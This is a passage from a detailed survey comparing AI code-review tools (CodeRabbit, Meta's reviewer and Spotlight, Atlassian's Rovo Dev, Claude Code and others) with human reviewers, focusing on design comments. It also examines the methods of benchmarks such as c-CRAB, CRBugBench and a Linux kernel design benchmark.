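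Cynthia and colleagues also compared each project's core developers, the most active fifth, with everyone else. Core developers defended an intentional decision in 29 percent of the discussions, compared with 17 percent for the others. They called the suggestion incorrect less often, in 11 percent of the discussions compared with 19 percent. Core developers are more likely to know why the code looks as it does, and some of them probably made the decisions in question.

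Developers who rejected CodeRabbit's comments increasingly did so because the trade-off was intended. That share of rejections rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month, while the share rejected as invalid fell at about the same rate. Better models may have reduced CodeRabbit's plain mistakes without giving it more information about teams' plans.

### Comments without replies

Lin and colleagues collected 332,693 CodeRabbit comments but analyzed only the 9 percent with replies. If developers reply mainly when they disagree, the acceptance rate for all comments could be well above 36 percent. The selection may also affect the mix of subjects, since developers seem more likely to answer a warning about a crash than a suggestion to tidy a function.

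A developer can also accept a comment in a reply without fixing the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) argues that applying a suggested edit, closing a comment thread and fixing the underlying problem are separate outcomes, and that studies often measure only one of them. Lin and colleagues measured what developers said they had done or would do. Their measure counts replies from developers who open a ticket for a large restructuring, which a search for later edits would miss, but it also counts promises that nobody kept. Whether a thread is marked as resolved is no more reliable, since developers had accepted 114 of the 470 unresolved comments in the sample that Cynthia and colleagues read.

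GPT-5.1 gave each comment only one subject label, as in Zhong and colleagues' study. None of the 13 categories covered questions or general discussion of design, so GPT-5.1 had to put those comments in other categories.

Some design concerns may be missing from the sample because GitHub limits where inline comments can go. CodeRabbit says that most code-hosting sites allow them only on changed lines and a few lines around them, so it puts comments on other lines in the review summary. If the shop already had a pricing function elsewhere, a comment attached to that function would appear in the summary, and a study of inline comments would miss it.

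The comparison with human reviewers is even weaker, because the 75:25 figure comes from other projects reviewed many years earlier, and Lin and colleagues had no human comments on the same pull requests. Modern tests and linters might also have changed what human reviewers mention.

### CodeRabbit since September 2025

A newer dataset, which runs to April 2026, gives a more balanced picture. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* includes 35,248 CodeRabbit comments on code written by five coding agents, whether or not anyone replied to them. CodeRabbit labelled about 36 percent of the comments as potential issues, 29 percent as refactoring suggestions and 16 percent as nitpicks (minor points of style). Most of the rest were diagnostic output or conversation. Even if every diagnostic or unlabelled comment reported a bug, bugs would make up only about 54 percent of the comments outside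 conversations.

This doesn't refute the 76 percent, because the headings don't match the research categories. In an earlier version of CodeRabbit's documentation, refactoring suggestions cover maintainability, performance and best practices. CodeRabbit put its proposal to add error handling to the polling function under that heading, but a researcher could reasonably class it as functional. AI agents also wrote all the code in the newer dataset, and they may make different mistakes from people. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that comments with replies are representative of everything CodeRabbit posts.

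The tool's settings also affect which kinds of comments it posts. According to CodeRabbit, its "chill" profile concentrates on bugs, security and essential fixes, while "assertive" adds style, best practices and minor improvements. CodeRabbit's configuration guide lists "chill" as the current default. A third profile, "quiet", posts only the most important comments inline and moves the others to the summary. A team that never changes the default may therefore see few comments on names or structure.

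CodeRabbit (2026) stated on a help page in March 2026 that its tool now posts fewer comments by default, to reduce noise. If the cuts fell mainly on minor improvements, the share of functional comments has probably risen again since Lin and colleagues collected their data. CodeRabbit has also replaced its old headings with six categories. One, "Maintainability & Code Quality", covers readability, structure and naming, and the others cover security, stability, data, correctness and performance.

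CodeRabbit's published test of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also measures bugs. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that the model caught 61.3 percent of the known bugs in CodeRabbit's test set, compared with 59.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was wider on harder reviews that involved several files, at 57.1 percent against 47.6 percent. Finding such bugs requires connecting distant parts of a program, as many design concerns do, so the newer model may also be better at design review, but the test did not score that separately.

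Teams can now give CodeRabbit more of the background it lacked when it made many of the comments that developers rejected. Since October 2026, CodeRabbit has read the rule files that teams write for Claude Code, including rules that apply only to certain folders (CodeRabbit, 2026). A team could use one to state that a folder contains a prototype and needs no error handling yet. The team would have to remove the rule when the prototype became a product, or CodeRabbit would keep overlooking the missing error handling.

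## Meta's AI reviewer, which comments on design more than people do

CodeRabbit mostly reported functional problems, but an AI reviewer at Meta commented on design more often than engineers did. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, classed 16.2 percent of its comments as being about design, compared with 3.6 percent of comments by Meta's engineers. This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI reviewers don't comment on design. However, the human sample contains only comments that led to code changes, while the AI sample also includes comments that engineers ignored, so the true gap may be much smaller. Engineers also seem to have accepted few of the AI reviewer's design comments.

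### Six themes and two samples

Maddila and colleagues started with 18,000 comments by human reviewers at Meta, each stored with the original code and the change that followed. They added 712 AI comments that engineers had acted on. A language model proposed themes for the comments and merged overlapping themes in 40 rounds of comparison. Two researchers checked part of the result. The process produced six themes.

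A second process, which the researchers call a tagger, gave a language model each comment, the code it referred to and the definitions of the themes. The model could assign more than one theme to a comment. The researchers ran the tagger on 2,000 randomly chosen human comments and 2,000 randomly chosen AI comments:

| Theme | What it covers | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness & Reliability | whether the code works, bug prevention, input checks | 44.4% | 25.5% |
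| Code Quality & Maintainability | readability, modularity, long-term health of the code | 19.2% | 22.9% |
| Security | vulnerabilities, access control | 19.1% | 2.0% |
| Best Practices & Standards | project conventions, documentation | 7.2% | 30.8% |
| Performance & Efficiency | use of computing resources | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Code Design | high-level architecture, separation of concerns | 3.6% | 16.2% |

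In the discount example, the missing check for an unknown code would come under Correctness & Reliability, and the misleading name `check_coupon` would come under Code Quality because it affects readability. Only the complaint that a pricing rule doesn't belong in `emails.py` would clearly count as Code Design. Meta's definition is therefore narrow, and it covers the concerns one would least expect from a tool that reads only the lines it is given.

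The difference in design comments, roughly 320 from the AI reviewer against 70 from people, is too large to be chance. Errors by the tagger are a bigger worry, because Maddila and colleagues don't report checking its labels against human labels. Modularity, which belongs to Code Quality, is especially hard to tell from separation of concerns, which belongs to Code Design. But if the two themes are combined, the AI reviewer is still ahead, 39 percent to 23 percent.

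Part of the gap arises because shares must add up to 100 percent. The AI reviewer's share of comments on correctness and security was 36 percentage points lower than people's, so other themes had to make up more of its comments. Leaving out correctness, security and performance removes this effect. Code Design still makes up 23 percent of the AI reviewer's remaining comments, about double the 12 percent for people.

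The human figures are also unusually low. Only 30 percent of the human comments fall under Code Quality, Best Practices and Code Design, which together roughly correspond to evolvability, while earlier studies of human review found about 75 percent. The restriction to successful comments can't fully explain the difference, because Beller and colleagues also counted only edits that programmers had made. Meta's researchers may have removed many small requests when they selected "actionable" comments, or the tagger may have put more of them under correctness than earlier researchers would have.

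Meta's tool may also have more opportunity to raise broad objections than some others. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a predecessor that wrote general comments on a whole diff (Meta's term for a pull request) as well as inline comments. If the newer reviewer does the same, Maddila and colleagues may have captured design concerns that studies of inline comments miss. They don't name the model that wrote the 2,000 AI comments or say when the comments were written.

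### Which AI comments engineers accepted

The 712 accepted AI comments had passed a demanding test. Engineers had reacted positively to each one, at least one person had replied, and someone had then addressed the problem. Design made up only 3.3 percent of them. Dividing each theme's share of the accepted comments by its share of all AI comments gives a rough idea of what engineers accepted most readily:

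| Theme | All AI comments | Accepted AI comments | Accepted ÷ all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.0% | 20.1% | 10.1 |
| Performance & Efficiency | 2.7% | 8.1% | 3.0 |
| Correctness & Reliability | 25.5% | 46.1% | 1.8 |
| Code Quality & Maintainability | 22.9% | 19.0% | 0.8 |
| Code Design | 16.2% | 3.3% | 0.2 |
| Best Practices & Standards | 30.8% | 3.5% | 0.1 |

If both samples came from the same pool of comments, a ratio of 1 would mean that engineers accepted comments on that theme as often as the average comment. They would have accepted design comments a fifth as often as average and correctness comments 1.8 times as often. They would therefore have been about nine times as likely to accept a correctness comment as a design comment.

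The security figure makes these ratios hard to take literally. If engineers accepted security comments ten times as often as the average comment, the average acceptance rate can't have been above 10 percent, or the security rate would exceed 100 percent. If 5 percent of all AI comments passed the three-part test, for example, half of the security comments and 1 percent of the design comments would have passed. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the two samples differ in some other way, and they may come from different periods, versions of the tool or parts of the company. The ratios therefore suggest that design comments did worse than correctness comments, but they aren't a reliable measure of the difference.

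Maddila and colleagues go further and conclude that engineers act on AI comments about correctness, security and code quality at rates comparable to those for human comments. Their data can't show this, because they compare only the mix of subjects among comments that engineers acted on. That mix could be the same for AI and human comments even if engineers ignored nearly everything the AI wrote.

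The test for acceptance may also have excluded some design comments that engineers agreed with. If an engineer moved the discount function as an AI comment suggested but did not reply, the comment would not be among the 712.

### Human design comments that left no trace

The sample includes only human comments that led to a code change, so the closest comparison is with accepted AI comments. Design comments make up about the same share of both, 3.3 percent for the AI reviewer and 3.6 percent for people. The larger gap comes from comparing all of the AI reviewer's comments with only the human comments that led to a change.

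Design discussions are particularly likely to fail this filter because they can end without a code change to store with the comment. They may instead end in an explanation, a task for later or, as in the OpenStack figures, a withdrawn patch.

El Zanaty and colleagues, who didn't select comments by outcome, found design shares of 9 and 14 percent, much closer to the AI reviewer's 16.2 percent. The comparison is rough because Meta would probably put some of the study's design categories, such as poor performance, under other themes.

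Some design discussion also takes place before anyone submits code. El Zanaty surveyed 94 developers, and 15 percent thought that teams should discuss design before code review rather than during it. When a team has settled the design in a planning meeting, human reviewers have little reason to raise it again, but an AI reviewer without information from that meeting may still object to it. A higher share of design comments could then reflect missing information as much as a focus on structure.

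### Atlassian's design comments

Atlassian's published resolution rates for its AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, help show how much this selection might matter. In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to sort 4,000 of Rovo Dev's comments from June and July 2025 by type. They counted a comment as resolved if a later commit changed the exact line it was attached to.

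| Type of comment | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Readability | 43.3% |
| Bugs | 41.9% |
| Maintainability | 36.2% |
| Design | 28.6% |

Developers resolved design comments least often, at about 0.7 times the rate of the other three types combined. This gap is much smaller than the one Meta's figures imply. Atlassian suggests that design comments often require broader changes or more discussion, so developers are less likely to deal with them in the same pull request.

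The categories are somewhat imprecise. Atlassian's design category includes handling null values, such as Python's `None`, and suggestions to add checks. The missing check in the discount function, a typical local defect, could therefore count as design. GPT-4.1's labels also agreed only moderately with human labels (a kappa of 0.42), although the two people who labelled the same comments agreed well with each other (0.80 or more).

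Like other measures based on later edits, this one misses fixes in another file or a later pull request, so developers may have acted on more than 28.6 percent of the design comments. It also counts unrelated edits to the same line.

Still, these rates allow a rough correction to Meta's human figure. If human design comments at Meta led to changes 0.7 times as often as other comments, the 3.6 percent among successful comments would correspond to about 5 percent of all human comments, and the AI reviewer would still raise design about three times as often. But if human design comments failed to lead to changes as often as Meta's AI design comments apparently did, the corrected figure would be about 17 percent, and the gap would disappear. OpenStack's 9 to 14 percent lies between these estimates. Meta's AI reviewer certainly commented on design, but it is much less certain that it did so more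 often than the company's engineers.

Goldman and colleagues also ran Rovo Dev, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 300 merged pull requests from Atlassian and compared its 702 comments with 465 by people. According to Atlassian, people commented on design slightly more than Rovo Dev did, the reverse of the pattern at Meta. The same was true in a set of open-source projects. About 18.2 percent of Rovo Dev's comments were about bugs, compared with 6.5 percent of those by Atlassian's engineers. At Meta, a smaller share of the AI reviewer's comments than of people's were about correctness.

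One reason may be that Rovo Dev filters its comments. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) explains that Atlassian trained a small model on more than 50,000 past comments, each labelled by whether developers had resolved it. Rovo Dev posts only the comments that this model predicts are likely to lead to a change. Since developers resolve design comments least often, the filter should remove a larger share of them than of other comments.

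The published counts fit this explanation. After subtracting the other types, design accounts for at most 22 percent of the 702 comments in the comparison with people, and at most 9 percent of the 4,000 that Rovo Dev posted in daily use. However, the two sets come from different pull requests, and Goldman and colleagues don't say whether the 702 comments had passed through the filter.

### Wrong, or right but costly

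Maddila and colleagues suspect that many of the AI reviewer's design comments were inaccurate or impractical, because good design advice requires deep knowledge of the codebase. It may instead be that the comments were right but the changes were too much work.

There is some direct evidence that AI reviewers lack context. Engineers at Atlassian told the makers of Rovo Dev that it sometimes misunderstood the code around a change, and one complained that it had mistaken JavaScript for PHP. Rovo Dev's prompt contained the changed code, the pull request's title and description, and the related issue tracker entry, but little about the rest of the system. Tools that search the whole repository should make fewer such mistakes.

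Missing context also seems to explain some of the unresolved comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex that Cynthia and colleagues read. In 64 of the 470 discussions, the developer explained that the code suited conditions in the project that the AI reviewer couldn't see. Developers put off a suggestion they considered worthwhile in only 25 cases, and another 36 needed more discussion. But these comments covered all kinds of problems, not just design. The replies also probably understate how often lack of time was the reason, since a developer who has no time for a large change can ignore the comment.

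In Cynthia and colleagues' larger dataset, developers were not generally reluctant to act on evolvability comments. Totals calculated from the published counts show that 74 percent of these comments were rated useful, compared with 67 percent of functional comments. A comment counted as useful if a person marked it as resolved or said they had fixed the problem. The difference between the two rates may partly reflect which tools wrote the comments, because Copilot had the highest resolution rate and wrote most of the evolvability comments.

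Many evolvability comments are also easy to act on. Developers found 84 percent of them useful when the AI reviewer did not explain them, and most of those comments were about documentation, layout or naming. This fits the idea that developers accept improvements when the work is small. It fits the other explanation equally well, because correcting a sentence of documentation takes less knowledge of the system than moving a pricing rule.

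Large design changes tend to require both more knowledge and more work, so acceptance rates alone can't separate the two explanations. The evidence for missing context is more direct, but none of it isolates design comments. To settle the question, engineers who know the code would have to judge the rejected design comments on their merits, without having to make the changes, and Maddila and colleagues did not run such a test.

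### Spotlight

Meta's researchers used the mix of comments from human reviewers as a guide to what an AI reviewer should look for. They built a new reviewer, Spotlight, which picks out the few parts of a diff that most need a person's attention. It prioritizes correctness, security and performance, and gives less weight to subjects that the existing reviewer raised too often compared with people, such as style and best practices. Meta also uses Spotlight's results to help decide which diffs can be merged without peer review. If the human sample understates how often engineers discuss design, a tool built to match it will give design too little weight.

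Spotlight first uses a language model to propose parts of the diff that may have problems. In a second pass, the model keeps a proposal only if the claim is correct, fits the purpose of the change, follows the rules of the software framework, can be acted on, and would be acceptable to a senior engineer. Spotlight reads the full contents of the files that the diff modifies, but not the rest of the codebase. It could detect that `check_coupon` saves the order, but it would miss that the shop already had a pricing module elsewhere.

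Maddila and colleagues tested Spotlight and the existing reviewer on 298 diffs that engineers had written with AI assistants. Human reviewers had found a real problem in 208 of them. The other 90 were final versions with no comments, in which authors had fixed the problems that reviewers pointed out earlier. Both tools used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. A language model judged whether their findings matched the human comments. For the 208 diffs with known problems, the results were:

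| | Existing reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of the tool's findings that matched a human comment) | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Recall (share of human comments that the tool matched) | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Diffs that the tool correctly flagged as needing a comment | 23.9% | 58.2% |

Spotlight did about three times as well as the existing reviewer, but it still missed nine in ten of the human reviewers' concerns. The published averages for all 298 diffs imply that it also flagged about 38 percent of the 90 clean diffs, compared with about 5 percent for the existing reviewer. So it found more problems partly because it commented more readily. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real problems that the human reviewers missed.

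The benchmark is a poor test of design review. The researchers removed questions, minor points and any human comment that a reader couldn't verify from the diff alone. This last rule would exclude an objection that the discount function duplicates code in another part of the shop. They also matched the remaining comments to the usual mix of human comments, in which design accounts for 3.6 percent. At that rate, seven or eight of the 208 problems would concern design, so a tool could miss all of them and score almost the same.

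## Testing whether AI reviewers find what human reviewers found

AI reviewers miss most of the problems that people point out in the same pull requests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) turned human review comments into a set of tests called c-CRAB and used it to score four AI reviewers. The best, Claude Code, led to fixes for 32.1 percent of the human reviewers' concerns, and all four together led to fixes for 41.5 percent. The AI reviewers did poorly on design concerns. However, c-CRAB covers only concerns that a test can check, and an AI reviewer can fail a test if it identifies the right problem but proposes a different fix. Newer models find many more bugs on another benchmark, but that benchmark doesn't cover design.

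### Turning a human comment into a test

Meta's researchers let a language model decide whether an AI comment matched a human one, and older studies compared the wording of the comments.

Zhang and colleagues show that comparing the wording of review comments can fail badly. In a pull request to python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chatbots, the author added a check for badly formed button layouts. A human reviewer noticed that the code looked inside the first row of buttons before checking that it was a row, so the input `[1]` would cause an error. Codex described the same fault with the same input. Yet the two comments scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU, a common measure of shared word sequences. They scored 55 when compared using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, and that score doesn't settle whether the comments match.

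c-CRAB uses a test that runs on the code instead:

1. GPT-5.2 receives a human comment, the code that the reviewer saw, and the code after the author had dealt with the comment. It writes a test that fails on the earlier version and passes on the later one.
2. An AI reviewer receives the original pull request, without the human comment, and writes its own review.
3. A coding agent revises the original code according to the AI review. Zhang and colleagues used the same agent for every reviewer, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.
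4. The test runs on the revised code. If it now passes, the AI reviewer gets credit for the human reviewer's concern.

In the chatbot example, the test calls the function with `[1]` and checks that it returns `False` instead of raising an error. Codex's comment led the agent to a revision that passed. A test normally gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, whereas a language model's verdict may vary. The agent can still revise the code differently from one run to the next.

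### Pass rates of four AI reviewers

The final benchmark has 234 human comments from 184 pull requests. Of these comments, 42 have behavioural tests, which run the code and check what it does. The other 192 have structural tests, which search the source text for a pattern or check a function's parameters. "Structural" refers only to the test method, so the comment behind a structural test may be about either design or a bug.

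| AI reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent (open source) | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

The results date from March 2026, and Zhang and colleagues give no model versions for the four reviewers.

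Claude Code, PR-Agent and Codex each passed 16 of the 42 behavioural tests. Claude Code leads the other two only because it passed more structural tests (59, compared with 31 for Codex). It also wrote four times as many comments as Codex, so longer reviews may catch more of the concerns that don't show up when a program runs. However, Devin wrote as many comments as Claude Code and passed only 45 structural tests. The differences between Devin, PR-Agent and Codex are small enough to be due to chance.

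Combining the tools helped only a little. Claude Code passed 75 tests, and the other three added 22, for a total of 97. No tool led to a fix for the remaining 137 concerns.

Human comments score 100 percent on c-CRAB, but only because Zhang and colleagues removed every comment that didn't lead the coding agent to a passing revision. It would be fairer to compare AI reviewers with a second human reviewer who hadn't seen the first one's comments. That person would also miss some of the concerns the first one raised, and c-CRAB doesn't measure how many.

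A pass doesn't prove that the AI reviewer noticed the problem. An agent that rewrites a function for one reason may also fix something else, especially if the review contains seven comments. The comparison has no control run in which the agent revises the code without a review, so the agent may have fixed some of the problems without the review's help.

An AI review may be good even if it misses a concern that a human reviewer raised. Two annotators examined 92 AI comments on six randomly chosen pull requests and judged 77 (84 percent) useful. They counted a comment as useful if it pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. This standard is generous, since a valid suggestion can still not be worth the time of the pull request's author.

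### Results for design and maintainability

Two of the researchers sorted the comments into ten categories. Design covers how code interacts with other parts of the software, for example through the parameters and return values of an API. Maintainability includes readability, complexity, code organization and consistency with the project's practices. In the discount example, the unexplained `True, False` would count as design, and the misleading name and the wrong file as maintainability. The missing check would come under robustness, which covers unusual inputs.

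The AI reviewers commented on design, maintainability and documentation much less often than people did, and more often on robustness and testing. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that the tools' pass rates were high for robustness and functional correctness, and low for design and documentation. For maintainability, the rates ranged from 7.9 to 27.0 percent depending on the tool, compared with 20.1 to 32.1 percent for all tests.

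These pass rates measure recall, whereas the figures for Meta and CodeRabbit's reviews are shares of comments. The pass rates therefore don't contradict the finding that Meta's AI reviewer often commented on design.

Zhang and colleagues think the AI reviewers didn't know each project's conventions. In a pull request to PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, a human reviewer asked the author to write `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB`, to match the existing code. Someone who read only the changed lines couldn't guess this convention. An agent with access to the repository could probably have found it by searching, so part of the difficulty may be knowing what to look for. The researchers didn't test their explanation, which they could have done by giving the tools a written list of conventions.

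### A longer limit or a different field

In another pull request, to the analytics tool PostHog, whether Claude Code found the human reviewer's concern depends on how a match is defined. The author added a database field for a list of column names and declared each name as a `CharField(max_length=200)`, which holds at most 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code criticized the same line, warning that long names might not save correctly, but suggested either documenting the limit or raising it to 400, as in a similar field elsewhere.

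The coding agent followed Claude Code's advice and raised the limit. The revision failed because the test checked the source code for the word `TextField`. Zhang and colleagues gave the two comments to a language model, which judged that both raised the same concern.

Both verdicts are reasonable. An author who read either comment would learn that some data might not fit. But the human reviewer objected to having any limit, while Claude Code objected to the limit's size. Even with a limit of 400, a 401-character name would cause trouble.

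Claude Code's explanation was more accurate than the human reviewer's. The reviewer worried that three 60-character names would use up the space, but Django, the web framework, applies the limit to each name in the list separately, so all three would fit. Claude Code's score of zero doesn't reflect that it diagnosed the problem correctly, though its proposed fix was weaker.

When an AI reviewer and a human reviewer notice the same problem but propose different remedies, it seems best to count their concerns as the same for measuring recall, as the rules in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* would allow, and to score the remedies separately. But a design concern sometimes consists mostly of the change the reviewer wants. Suppose a human reviewer wants the discount function moved out of `emails.py`, and an AI reviewer proposes a comment explaining why it is there. Both have noticed the odd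 location, but the AI reviewer's proposal would leave the design unchanged.

Names are even harder to test. Suppose the human reviewer wants `check_coupon` renamed to `apply_coupon`, and the AI reviewer proposes `redeem_coupon`. A test that searches for `apply_coupon` would reject `redeem_coupon`, although that name also makes clear that the function does more than check the coupon. A looser test that requires only that the old name be gone would accept `redeem_coupon`, but it would also accept `verify_coupon`, which is as misleading as the original.

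Two of the researchers checked whether 50 of the c-CRAB tests captured the human comments they were based on. They agreed with each other on 84 percent of the tests. The disagreements involved tests that covered only part of a comment or required one particular implementation, as the `TextField` test does.

Tests that cover only part of a concern can give AI reviewers too much credit. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* gives the example of a function that should reject zero and all negative quantities. The reviewer's comment mentions only the input −3, so a test based on it passes once the code rejects negative numbers, even if the code still accepts zero. In the paper's experiment with small artificial programs, checks written from comments alone marked a problem as fixed in 13 percent of the cases where it remained. All the problems in the experiment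 concerned how the programs behaved when run. A test for good structure would probably be harder to write from a comment.

### How 1,313 comments became 234

Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 human comments and kept fewer than one in five. GPT-5.2 first removed comments that didn't identify a specific problem that a test could verify, which left 595. This step excluded praise and acknowledgements, but also requests for clarification and probably some objections that reviewers phrase as questions.

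GPT-5.2 then had up to three attempts to write a test for each remaining comment, and it succeeded for 481. Some of the other 114 may have been about qualities that are hard to judge as pass or fail, such as whether a function is easy to read.

The last step removed another 247 comments, more than half of those that had a working test. Zhang and colleagues gave each human comment to the coding agent, which tried to revise the code, and dropped the comment if no revision passed the test. This step is reasonable because if the agent can't fix a problem even with the human reviewer's advice, its failure with an AI review is not evidence about the AI reviewer. But the step also favours comments that are explicit and call for small changes. A reviewer who writes only "this belongs with the pricing code" relies on the programmer to know where that code is and which other files to edit.

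The filtering makes the results harder to apply to design review as a whole, because the design concerns that remained were relatively concrete. The AI reviewers still did poorly on them. They probably wouldn't do better on vaguer and broader concerns, but c-CRAB can't be used to test this.

### How far experts and AI judges agree

*SWR-Bench* (2025) uses a language model to check whether an AI review contains the problems that people identified. The model's verdicts agreed with human judgement about 90 percent of the time. The AI reviewers were better at finding functional errors, such as bugs, than other problems, such as outdated documentation. c-CRAB found a similar weakness but scores reviews with tests, so its tests are unlikely to be the only cause.

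Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, object that the reference answers in SWR-Bench still depend on subjective human choices. Experts' judgements also differed in their own study, in which two software engineers and a technical director independently labelled 60 comments by an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 as reports of the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, or noise. Pairs of experts agreed on 48 to 75 percent of the comments. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority of the experts on 72 percent, but matched all three on only 28 percent.

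Pereira and colleagues then had three language models judge the same reviews with the same instructions. These are their verdicts on one set of reviews, which GPT-5-mini wrote in a single pass:

| Judge | Known bugs found | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.0% | 36.6% |

The judges nearly agreed on how many known bugs the reviews had found, because they could compare each comment with a written description of the bug. They disagreed widely on whether the comments were useful. Depending on the judge, a researcher could report that nearly all of a tool's comments were useful or that most were not. Design comments will rarely match the known bug, so their score depends almost entirely on whether a judge considers them valid suggestions or noise. The 84 percent figure for the c-CRAB sample depends on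 the same kind of judgement, though people made it and could inspect the whole repository.

Disagreement among experts also limits the recall we can reasonably expect. If three experienced people can't agree on whether a comment is worth making, we shouldn't expect any reviewer to reproduce all of one person's comments.

### Benchmarks that count only bugs

Researchers can avoid much of this subjectivity by testing only for bugs. Pereira and colleagues took bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects and traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it. They used a language model to discard refactoring and documentation changes, and instructed the AI reviewers to ignore style. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of 174 known bugs. These systems were given only the diff and the pull request's description, and could not open other files. Gemini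 Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8 percent of the bugs, although the three judges rated an average of 78 percent of its comments useful.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer models with access to the whole repository. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews code with little human supervision. The paper's benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from private code at a large company. Human reviewers had pointed out about half of the open-source bugs before the code was merged, and people reported the rest later.

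Yang and colleagues reject unfiltered human comments as a standard for AI reviewers. They argue that code authors may accept trivial remarks for social reasons and that human reviewers overlook valid points. They therefore used a language model to remove comments about style, naming and refactoring, and left the "more subjective or domain-specific aspects" of review to people. This filtering makes the results easier to interpret but removes most design concerns.

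The best model, Claude Opus 5, reported 71.9 percent of the open-source bugs in its five highest-ranked comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, reported 47.7 percent. Results on the company's private code were up to 25.5 percent lower, partly because reviewers could recognize only 23 percent of the private bugs from the diff alone, compared with 46 percent of the open-source bugs.

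The default prompt encouraged models to report only important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked for a more comprehensive review, the share of bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found rose by about 5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5 barely improved. Some models may therefore leave out problems they could report, possibly including design concerns.

When the AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. They opened that file in 95.6 percent of all runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment stated what the code was supposed to do. A misleading function name, such as `check_coupon`, could have the same effect if the model accepted it as accurate.

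People did better than AI reviewers on bugs that affected maintainability (odds ratio 2.7) and worse on severe bugs. But much of the maintainability advantage may come from how Yang and colleagues collected the bugs. They counted a bug as found by people if a reviewer had mentioned it before the merge, and as missed if someone reported it afterwards. Users report crashes but seldom report that code is hard to maintain, so the data would rarely include maintainability problems that human reviewers missed.

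Rankings can also differ between benchmarks. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested seven models on MCR-Bench, and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall, at 63 percent, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 56 percent. In CRBugBench, Haiku 4.5 came last of ten models. Most of the others were newer, but the older GPT-5-mini also ranked above it. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another, and even weaker evidence of how well it would raise design concerns.

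The progress on bugs suggests that current tools would pass more of c-CRAB's robustness and correctness tests than the tools of March 2026 did. CodeRabbit's tests of later models don't show whether design review has also improved. Its test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, published in September 2026, looks at which bugs the model catches, as does its test of GPT-6 Astra.

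## Design rules and APIs in the Linux kernel and other projects

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers only on design, not on bugs. Even with the kernel's full code and an instruction to look for design trade-offs, existing tools found only 24 to 36 percent of the concerns that kernel developers had raised. Giving one agent records of past design decisions made its comments more accurate but didn't help it find more concerns, so missing context seems to explain only part of why AI reviewers miss them.

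### A design comment on a six-line patch

Kernel developers send their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, and reviewers reply by email. Kartikey (2025), in *[PATCH] mm/memfd*, proposed a six-line fix for a security hole. The kernel sometimes gave programs large blocks of memory, called huge pages, without erasing them first, so a program could read data left over from earlier use. The patch erased each block with the function `folio_zero_range()`.

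Two developers who know this part of the kernel, David Hildenbrand and Oscar Salvador, asked for `folio_zero_user()` instead. Both functions erase the memory. Hildenbrand preferred `folio_zero_user()` because it is optimized for huge pages, and Salvador preferred it because the kernel's other code for this job already uses it.

To make this comment, a reviewer had to know that the second function exists and suits huge pages better, and that the kernel normally erases these pages in another function, `hugetlb_no_page()`. None of this is in the six lines. Even Hugh Dickins, who is listed for the file, admitted he knew little about huge pages and brought in the people who maintain that code.

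As with the PyTorch Lightning convention, an AI reviewer could find `hugetlb_no_page()` by searching the code, but nothing in the patch suggests looking for it.

Salvador also confirmed two local defects by comparing the two pieces of code. The function Kartikey was fixing didn't take a lock that similar code takes, and it didn't mark the memory's contents as valid. Hildenbrand then asked, "Can we factor that out to merge both paths?" Kartikey's next version, *[PATCH v2] mm/memfd*, fixed both defects and made the smaller design change, using `folio_zero_user()`. Kartikey left the larger change, merging the two paths, for Salvador to do later.

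### From emails to a benchmark

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark from the mailing list for memory management, the part of the kernel that Kartikey's patch belongs to. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to extract each technical suggestion from 6,542 review discussions from January 2025 to August 2026. The model then grouped suggestions about the same question into a "decision case". Each case records the problem, the kind of code that led to it, the options with their pros and cons, and what the developers chose and why.

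The researchers kept a case only if the developers had considered at least two options and the kernel had later adopted the patch with the change they had agreed on. Two more language models checked the remaining cases, followed by two people, who agreed with each other fairly well (kappa of 0.64). This left 79 design trade-offs in 72 patch series, which are sets of related patches.

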